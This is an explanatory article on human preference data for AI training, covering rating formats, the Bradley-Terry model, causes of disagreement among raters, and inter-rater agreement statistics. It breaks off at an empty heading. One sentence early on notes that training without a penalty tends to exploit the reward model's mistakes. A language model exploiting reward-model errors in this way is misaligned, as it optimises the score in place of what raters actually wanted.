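# How reliably raters interpret the question in human preference data for AI alignment

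## What are raters asked, and what would make their answers reliable?

Human preference data record people's judgments about what AI models produce. Most commonly, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect large numbers of these judgments to train language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to compare finished models. The main training method that uses these judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

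Raters are the people who judge the responses, and a preference label is a recorded judgment that one response is better than another. A rater's reading of the question is what they take it to mean. Raters usually have to apply a broad word such as "helpful" or "harmful" to a particular piece of text. Two raters can read the word differently, and the same rater's reading can change over a few months. The standard training methods don't account for either possibility.

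Developers use raters because many of the qualities they want in a response are hard to write down as rules for a program to check. People can often tell which of two explanations is clearer or which tone is kinder, and they find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes three further stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people wrote. In the second, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their preference labels to give any response a numerical score. In the third, the language model generates responses to many prompts,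 the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The third stage trains the language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Raters never see most of the responses their judgments shape, because the reward model scores them instead. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the preference labels without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same assumptions about how raters choose.

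Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", a former president. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that response. A label like this records only which response the user preferred, so both responses may be good or both may be wrong.

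Commercial vendors collect much of this data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical small contract, which costs about $500,000 and has weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand and refine them during the first weeks, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Outsiders rarely see those instructions. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect them, so the exact question that raters answered is not public for most leading models.

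### Human raters in 2026

Human judgments now supply only part of the training signal. For mathematics and code, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs a test. They also use AI feedback, where another model makes the comparison in place of a human rater. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. It also reports that AI preference data perform about as well as human data in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

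AI companies still use human preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. In *Position*, a paper on whether rater responses reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that such data remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Arena, a company that evaluates models by having users vote between the responses of two models, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

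### The forms the question takes

Developers put the question to raters in several ways.

| Format | What the rater does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Picks the better response; some interfaces also offer a tie | Arena |
| Strength of preference | Marks a point between "A much better" and "B much better" | Anthropic's early assistants, with 8 points and no tie |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Judges one response by itself | Scores that developers keep beside the comparisons |
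| Score from 0 to 100 | Places one item on a fine scale | PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of one response | Buttons in public chat products |
| Separate criteria | Answers once for each quality, such as helpfulness and harmfulness | Training with several reward functions |

The rating format affects what the rater has to decide. In *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, Lambert shows a rater who gives 4 out of 5 to the sentence "Paris is the capital of France, known for the Eiffel Tower." To give that score, the rater needs some idea of what a 5 would look like. In a second example, the rater compares the bare answer "Paris." with a version that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower, and picks the longer one. The rater doesn't need an absolute standard for this comparison, but still has to decide whether the extra facts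 make the answer better or merely longer. If the interface has no tie button, the rater has to choose even when they see no difference.

Much of this detail is lost before training. Most developers train on comparisons and reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected", even when raters marked how strongly they preferred one response. A rater who found A slightly better and a rater who found B dreadful then produce the same label. Rating each criterion separately preserves more of the detail. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes training with several reward functions at once, for qualities such as helpfulness, harmfulness and verbosity. This makes each question narrower, though "helpful" is still a broad term even when rated separately.

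Written instructions can narrow the question further. OpenAI published the full rater instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which include pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Lambert describes that document as the specification that actually shapes the labels.

### One score for every rater

To get from thousands of separate choices to a single score for each response, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

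P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the responses' scores, which the reward model has to estimate because nobody observes them directly. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88.

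Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the training algorithm raises the score of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Adding ten points to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

The formula has no term that identifies the rater, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, the model assumes that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the model assumes the same level of noise for every rater. Each rater's choice is in effect a noisy measurement of a single shared score. If seven raters in ten choose A, the model gives A a somewhat higher score and treats the other three choices as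 chance.

Statisticians have loosened the assumption by giving each rater a number β, so that the probability becomes sigmoid(β(r(A) − r(B))). A rater with a high β follows the shared score r closely, and a rater with a β of zero is guessing. Raters can then differ in reliability, but r is still the same for all of them.

### Three careful raters and one health question

In survey research and psychology, a construct is the quality that a question is supposed to measure, such as helpfulness. Reliability is how far repeated measurement gives the same result, whether from different raters or from the same rater at another time. Validity is how far the answers measure the construct. Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish the construct from the indicator, the concrete question or scale that stands in for it. In their example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally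 supportive, and a third actionable. They call these "different constructs sharing a label".

Suppose a user writes, "The pharmacy measured my blood pressure at 138 over 88. Is that bad?" A short response says that one reading like this is not an emergency, and suggests measuring at home every morning for a week and showing the numbers to a doctor. A longer, six-paragraph response explains what the two numbers mean, how doctors classify them, what can raise them, how high blood pressure contributes to strokes, and which kinds of drug lower it. Three raters see both responses and the question "Which response is more helpful?"

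Ruth takes "helpful" to mean informative and chooses the long response. Omar takes it to mean reassuring and chooses the short one, because the user sounds worried and the long response mentions strokes. Jean takes it to mean easy to act on and also chooses the short response, because it tells the user what to do tomorrow morning. All three read both responses carefully, and each would make the same choice again if they saw the pair next month.

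Two raters chose the short response and one chose the long. From these labels alone, the Bradley-Terry model gives the short response a probability of two thirds, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.7 points. None of the three found the choice close, but the result looks like a close call with one dissenter. Omar and Jean chose the same response while answering different questions, so they would disagree on another pair. If the short response had said only that such readings are common and rarely urgent, and the long one had contained the week's plan, Omar would have chosen the short response, and Jean and Ruth the long one.

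A separate β for each rater does not solve this. Ruth would look unreliable on the original pair and Omar on the altered one, while neither has been guessing. What differs between them is r itself, the quality they are scoring. (What a reward model makes of many such labels is a larger matter, since it sees thousands of pairs and usually no explanation for any of them.)

Agreement among raters also would not show that they read the question as the developer intended. Suppose the developer wanted responses that are easy to act on, but hired three raters who had spent the previous year checking facts in encyclopedia articles. All three might read "helpful" as informative and choose the long response, this month and next. Their labels would be perfectly reliable but would still train the model towards something the developer did not intend. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that a single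 rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may pass every test of consistency, because the answers reflect a real preference about the wrong construct. If the developer never decided which reading was right, or wanted a mixture of the three without specifying the proportions, validity is hard even to assess.

How much this matters depends on the pair. In the PRISM example, the three readings lead to the same choice because an out-of-date name is neither informative nor useful, and offers little comfort. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is probably true of many rating tasks with a clear difference in quality. They argue that combining raters' answers works reasonably well when three conditions hold: the raters share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable over time and across contexts, and the interface records those views without systematic distortion.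 Disagreement is then mostly random error, and averaging removes much of it. Ruth, Omar and Jean meet the second and third conditions but not the first, so adding more raters like them would only give a more precise estimate of how common each reading is.

Developers seldom publish enough to show whether the conditions hold. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between raters. Such statistics would be a start, but they wouldn't show why raters disagreed. The same two-to-one split could arise because Ruth carelessly clicked on the long response without reading either. Or all three raters might understand "helpful" as serving the user's long-term health, but disagree about whether knowing the risks is worth a night of worry. The remedy depends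 on the cause. A developer can discard careless answers, and has reason to fix the question if raters read it differently. Where values differ, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to fit the model to different users.

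## Why do raters read the same question differently?

Ruth, Omar and Jean disagreed over the meaning of one criterion in the rating question, "helpful". Raters can also differ over what the user's prompt asks for, how much each criterion counts when two conflict, and what the points on the response scale mean. Defining "helpful" more precisely would not resolve a disagreement between raters who understood the user's request differently.

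### What the user asked for

The question "When did Malaysia become independent?" has two defensible answers. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how two raters can know the same history, apply the same standard of correctness and still choose different responses.

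Chua and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 Malaysian raters and 107 prompts on local subjects such as language policy, religion and work. Three raters saw each prompt with three responses, marked every response as acceptable or not, and gave a short written reason. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several valid interpretations coexist. The count alone is weak evidence for that, because the raters accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern.

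For a prompt about a village proverb, all three raters accepted a response that gave practical advice. Two of them also accepted a response that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. A rater forced to choose only one response would have had to decide whether the user wanted advice or an explanation.

Raters can also read everyday prompts differently. While NVIDIA was collecting scores for its public dataset *HelpSteer2*, the researchers and their vendor had to clarify how raters should judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions were unclear (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). *Beyond the Binary* separates prompts that allow several correct answers from pairs of responses that merely paraphrase each other. Raters may disagree over both, but disagreement over paraphrases may not come from reading the prompt differently.

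### What "better" or "harmful" means

Developers sometimes leave the criterion undefined on purpose. For its early Helpful and Harmless dataset, Anthropic let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions to define" helpfulness and harmlessness (quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking.

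*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of that dataset, shows how much this leaves to interpretation. The auditors sorted 400 items twice, as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. The totals barely changed between rounds, from 162 to 170 harmful items and from 54 to 60 acceptable ones. But agreement on individual items was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

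In one item, a user asked the model what it thought of the Black Lives Matter movement. The model replied that it wouldn't say it supported the movement, because it would rather see more careful thinking and less confrontation. One rater called this harmful and another found it acceptable. Perhaps one took "harmful" to include disparaging a civil rights movement, while the other reserved the word for text that could lead to injury or abuse. It is equally possible that they agreed on the definition but disagreed about the politics.

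### When criteria conflict

Raters can agree on what every criterion means and still rank the criteria differently. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. A good response should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid alarming them. One response tells the user to see a doctor immediately and mentions a possible brain tumor. Another assures the user that they are healthy and only need sleep. A rater who cares more about avoiding alarm than about accuracy may prefer the second. Omar's case was different because he took "helpful" to mean reassuring.

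Buyl and colleagues measured how often such conflicts arise among 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favored, using the test portions of two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses.

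The researchers then counted how often the human label sided with each principle in a conflict, and gave every principle c a weight w(c) such that

P(label sides with c over d) = sigmoid(w(c) − w(d))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with principles in place of responses. In Anthropic's data, "reject cruelty" and "avoid racism and sexism" ranked near the top and "be helpful" near the bottom, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm. No principle prevailed in every conflict. The analysis pools all raters, so it can't show whether different people ranked the principles differently or the same people decided case by case.

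Conflicts between principles also leave much unexplained. Even when at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it, the human label in Anthropic's data favored the other response 29% of the time. Some of those labels may be careless, and others may reflect a principle missing from the list or a mistake by GPT-4o about what a principle implies.

### What a 4 means

Two raters can notice the same flaw and still give different scores. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked eight crowdworkers to rate how completely a model answered questions about news articles. The workers chose "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", and explained each choice.

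One question asked whether Egypt's ousted president, Mohamed Morsi, had a lot of supporters, and the model's answer cited tens of thousands of people demonstrating against him. Two raters pointed out that the answer described the wrong side, but one marked it "missing all" and the other "missing major".

Some raters were consistently more lenient than others. On one set of answers, one worker marked 69% as complete, while two others marked 43% and 48%. Carelessness is unlikely to be the cause, since an independent expert who read 630 of the explanations found 87% of them plausible.

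Raters can also see a difference between two responses that their scores don't show. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two responses separately and then said which was better. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. A score of 3 evidently covers a range of quality, and the scale doesn't define where that range ends.

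These four kinds of difference can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the raters, and notes that they interact. For example, raters with different backgrounds may read an ambiguous text differently. A rater from Sabah may think of 1963 sooner than one from Kuala Lumpur.

### Ten causes of disagreement in two datasets

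In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of why raters disagree about AI responses. They studied two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of responses, and obtained the individual judgments, which the public versions had left out.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four raters compared the two responses in each pair and marked one as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. The 189 raters came from Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those its makers dropped for high disagreement. Three to five raters per pair, from a pool of roughly 1,000 in the United States, scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the difference between the two scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant.

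Pairs counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since MultiPref's raters chose between responses and HelpSteer2's scored them one at a time. But strong opposition, where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, was more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of all pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

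The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. A task is underspecified when its prompt lacks information and can reasonably be read in several ways.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response describes itself as a database server, the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
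| Style: verbosity | Is a gold or a silver necklace a better gift? 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | Two regional hot pots, compared feature by feature or under separate headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
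| Refusal: safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically: one response rejects the idea, the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | A garbled sum: one response says it can't work it out, the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a false premise about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
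| Errors | A number theory question that one response answers with the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Safety refusals are absent from HelpSteer2, probably because of its prompts, which come mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater mistakes. They also show that standard reward models score response pairs that raters disagree on about as decisively as pairs they agree on. The "errors" in the table are errors in the responses. A rater may miss one or may notice it and consider it minor, so even this category includes both missed errors and differences in judgment.

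To test the scheme, three authors independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for choosing the exact same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is moderate, so the percentages are rough, and a difference of a few points between two causes may not be meaningful.

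A more serious limit is that the authors inferred the causes from the prompts and responses and never asked the raters. When one response has 356 words and the other 53, a coder will naturally record verbosity. But the rater may have chosen the short response about the necklace because it said that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. The scheme also cannot detect differences in how raters use a scale, because the text of a response would not reveal them.

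Raters' own explanations offer a partial check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) counts keywords in the reasons raters gave for their preferences in a later NVIDIA dataset. About 49% of the reasons mentioned correctness, a similar share mentioned coherence, and 31% mentioned verbosity. Correctness is therefore more common in these reasons than errors are in the table. Both results can be right, because the keyword count also covers pairs on which raters agreed. Raters probably agree on many of those pairs because one response contains an obvious mistake, and disagree on other pairs because of length and layout. Nobody has yet published the direct test, which would be to ask raters who disagreed on a pair what each of them had been judging.

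### Does the format create the disagreement?

If some items are ambiguous in themselves, they should divide raters however a developer words the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 items, each a conversation with two possible responses. Half came from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's dataset and half from the "harmless" part.

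The raters were 33 computer science graduate students who had an hour of interactive training. Their instructions were to judge "quality", which was deliberately left undefined so that personal interpretations could come through. Two students judged each item, and each student judged the same items in two formats, at different times and in a new order. In one format, they scored each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and either chose one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither.

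Overall, raters agreed about as much when scoring single responses as when comparing pairs. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40, respectively. They found no support for the common belief that people judge pairs more reliably than single responses.

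However, the items that raters disagreed on were mostly different in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when its two raters were at least three points apart. The sets of ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. They conclude that the difficulty of rating depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items.

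The students also disagreed with themselves. The preference implied by a student's scores matched the one they stated directly in 60% of cases (kappa 0.50), only a little better than the agreement between two different students using the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. Raters who see a single response tend to ask whether it is good enough, while raters who see a pair tend to focus on how the two differ, which may be only in length or tone.

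The evidence that format has an effect is suggestive, but the study probably overstates that effect. No student repeated the same format, so the self-disagreement includes any inconsistency that would have appeared without a change of format. With two raters per item, one odd judgment is enough to make an item look ambiguous, which would lower the overlap even if some items really were harder. Two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by roughly 0.10 to 0.15, so an overlap of 0.25 means the items have some effect. The study compared people with language models but did not compare groups of people, so it provides little evidence about which human differences matter.

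The two formats matched much more closely in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference between the two helpfulness scores, compared with 0.55 for the students. But the HelpSteer2-Preference raters gave their scores and their preference in one sitting, and the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. Both steps would probably raise the correlation.

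### Taste or reading?

Style accounts for the largest group of causes in the table, and researchers disagree about how to interpret disagreements over style. Zhang and colleagues treat them as a matter of individual taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, similarly treats the different weights raters may give to accuracy, conciseness, empathy or tone as expressions of the diversity of human values rather than errors. On this view, two raters who disagree about length have both understood the question but have different preferences, and a developer who forces them to agree discards information about what people want.

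Raters may read the question differently because it doesn't specify for whom a response should be better. A rater can answer for themselves, for the person who wrote the prompt, or for a typical user. Two raters who share a taste for short answers could therefore choose different responses. One might choose the 53-word response about necklaces because they would want it, while the other chooses the 356-word response because they think someone who asks a chatbot about a gift is probably undecided and would welcome some things to consider.

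Some of the causes fit this second account better than the first. Zhang and colleagues say raters disagree over complexity because the responses suit users with different backgrounds and goals. For example, the user who asked about Schrödinger's cat had overheard the term and wasn't sure what it meant. Whether the answer should include the Copenhagen interpretation depends on how much physics the user knows, which isn't in the prompt. This is underspecification, though it appears under style in the table. Underspecification could also cause much of the disagreement over verbosity.

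Taste more naturally explains the disagreement over the refried beans recipe, since two raters could know exactly who wanted it and still disagree about which verses were funnier. Disagreements about format probably come partly from taste and partly from different assumptions about what the reader wants. Headings help a reader who wants to look something up and get in the way of one who wants to read straight through, but some people also just dislike them.

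One way to separate the two would be to tell raters who the user is and what they need, and see which disagreements remain. Existing datasets can't separate them because they don't record for whom each rater was judging. Even careful instructions can leave this unclear. When introducing their Malaysian study to raters, Chua and colleagues asked whether each response was "acceptable to you", and stressed raters' personal judgment and lived experience. In the rating instructions, they asked whether the response was acceptable "in the Malaysian context". A rater who personally disliked a response but thought most Malaysians would accept it could have answered either way.

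## How closely do raters agree with one another?

When raters interpret a question differently, some of their labels will differ too. Researchers usually look for this by having several raters judge the same items and measuring how often their labels match, which is called inter-rater agreement. They report it with several statistics, which can give very different numbers for the same data.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

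Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of responses, A and B, and choose the same one in 70 pairs. Two people tossing coins would already agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, which suits two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each rater chose A as often as before but without looking at the responses. If each rater picks A half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40.

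If both raters pick A 80% of the time and still agree on 70 of 100 pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. Both raters choose A in 65 pairs and B in only 5. Each rater chooses B 20 times, so chance alone would produce about 4 joint choices of B. The raters agree often because they both usually choose A, but they agree little more than chance would predict on which pairs are exceptions.

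Preference data mostly avoid this problem because developers shuffle the order of the two responses. It matters more for yes-or-no questions where one answer is rare, such as whether a response is harmful. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) asked 46 paid raters whether documents found by a search system fully resolved the user's query. Only 11.8% of the answers were yes, and kappa was 0.411, even though these figures imply that raters agreed about 88% of the time.

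Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, gave 0.846 for the same answers. For a yes-or-no question, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of yes answers. Here that is 0.21, compared with 0.79 for kappa. For the two raters who chose A 80% of the time, AC1 would be 0.56 and kappa 0.06. Neither statistic means much unless the researchers also publish the raw percentage agreement and how often raters gave each answer.

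Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, so it suits ordered answers, such as a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The penalty can be proportional to the distance between two answers (linear weights) or to the square of that distance (quadratic weights). With quadratic weights, a gap of four steps gets sixteen times the penalty of a gap of one.

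How disagreements are weighted can change kappa a good deal. Suppose two raters each choose A 40 times, B 40 times and a tie 20 times, and agree on 70 of the 100 pairs. Unweighted kappa is 0.53 regardless of how they disagree on the other 30. If a pair gets half credit when only one rater calls it a tie, kappa is 0.69 when all 30 disagreements are of that kind, and 0.38 when all 30 are between A and B.

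### More than two raters, and numerical scores

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each item it takes the share of rater pairs who agree, averages this over all items, and corrects for chance using the overall frequency of each answer. The raters can be different people from one item to the next, but the standard version requires the same number of ratings for every item.

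Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with gaps in the data, and with categories, ranks or scores. This makes it a good fit for crowdsourced ratings, where some items get three answers and others five. Its formula counts disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher decides how to measure the distance between two ratings. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

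For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) gives the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_items is the variance between items, V_raters is the variance between the raters' average scores, and V_error is the remaining variance. This version measures absolute agreement. A "consistency" version leaves out V_raters, so a rater who always scores one point lower than the others does not lower the ICC. Researchers may also report the ICC for a single rater or for the average of a panel, and the panel figure is normally higher.

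Schmidt and colleagues show how much these statistics can differ within one study. Three raters graded each set of documents from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571, below Krippendorff's threshold, while the ICC for the panel averages was 0.802, which is good by a common rule of thumb. When the researchers used each rater's grades to decide which of two result lists was better, raters agreed 72.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421. An ICC of 0.802 in this study and a kappa of 0.42 in another would therefore not mean that the raters here were twice as reliable.

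### What recent preference data show

Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements they classified. Two studies cover specialist work. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts compared long research reports written by AI systems, and in *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), computer science students compared AI-written research proposals. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), people judged pairs of chatbot answers. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers the broadest range of tasks, with raters comparing responses to 11 kinds of instruction.

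| Task | Pairs | Raters per pair | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref: choose a response or a tie | About 10,000 | 4 | Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2: score both responses from 1 to 5 | About 12,000 | 3 to 5 | Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| Research reports: choose one, no ties | 5,651 | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.428 |
| Research proposals: choose the better next experiment | 90 | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.238 |
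| Chatbot answers: choose one or a tie | 120 | 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 |
| Instructions of 11 kinds: choose a response or a tie | 1,752 | 4 | Match with the most common answer of the other three raters | 67.0% |

The rows of the table can't be ranked against one another, because even those with the same statistic differ in format and in how close the two responses were in quality. Lv and colleagues, for example, kept only the two best reports for each query and avoided obviously unequal pairs, which would tend to lower agreement. In every row, agreement is well above chance but far from complete.

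Comparisons within a study are safer, because the raters, format and statistic stay the same. In Lv and colleagues' study, experts agreed most on reports about law and regulation (Fleiss' kappa 0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and least on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues attribute this to some fields being easier to verify than others. Lyu and colleagues' results only partly fit that explanation. Their raters agreed most on reasoning over numerical data (74.3%), as it predicts, but least on open questions (59.5%), which include factual ones such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?" Raters may well agree on the facts in such cases but differ over how much explanation the user wanted.

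Any two experts in the research report study agreed 71.4% of the time, and Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels. Whether it is one depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose every expert agreed on 43% of the pairs because they were so clear, and chose at random on the rest. A perfect model would then match the majority label about 71% of the time. But if every expert had an 83% chance of picking the better report on every pair, a perfect model would match the majority about 92% of the time. The agreement figures alone can't distinguish these two cases, because both would produce about 71% agreement between any two experts and unanimous verdicts on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% that Lv and colleagues observed.

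Raters can have low agreement without being careless. The students who compared research proposals had an alpha of only 0.238, but in a few control pairs, where one proposal came from a crude keyword template, they picked the real proposal in 11 of 12 judgments.

### Filtering before the calculation

Some published figures are much higher. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.890 for its own data and 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference. The researchers collected at least three ratings per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs where those three still differed by more than two points. They attribute the high agreement partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

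Filtering alone can produce high agreement. If five raters chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always pick the same response, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement from raters who had read nothing. The HelpSteer3 raters were not tossing coins, and their six-point scale makes the effect weaker. But 0.890 measures agreement only among the labels that survived filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often two raters agreed beforehand. Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with every rating included, though those raters scored responses separately, so filtering may not account for the whole gap.

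### Disagreements about ties

In 63% of disagreements between two of the chatbot study's five raters, one rater had called a tie and the other had chosen an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (range 0.59 to 0.83).

This suggests that the raters often saw the same difference but varied in how large it had to be before they would name a winner. It isn't proof, because the pairs on which both raters made a choice are probably the easier ones. All the figures exclude a sixth rater, whom Casu and colleagues left out for agreeing less with the rest.

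Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. Casu and colleagues calculated the alpha of 0.47 after recording each verdict as the name of the preferred model, or a tie. When they used a weighted kappa to compare each rater's choices of A, B or a tie with those of the other four, the mean was 0.34. Part of the gap probably arises because six models and a tie make seven possible answers, which lowers the agreement expected by chance and so raises alpha. Raters had only three options for any one pair.

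Raters differ widely in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual raters called ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. Lv and colleagues banned ties because tied verdicts had made borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data in their pilot studies. A ban removes disagreement over whether a pair is tied, but two raters who see no difference and pick at random will still disagree half the time.

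### The correlation trap

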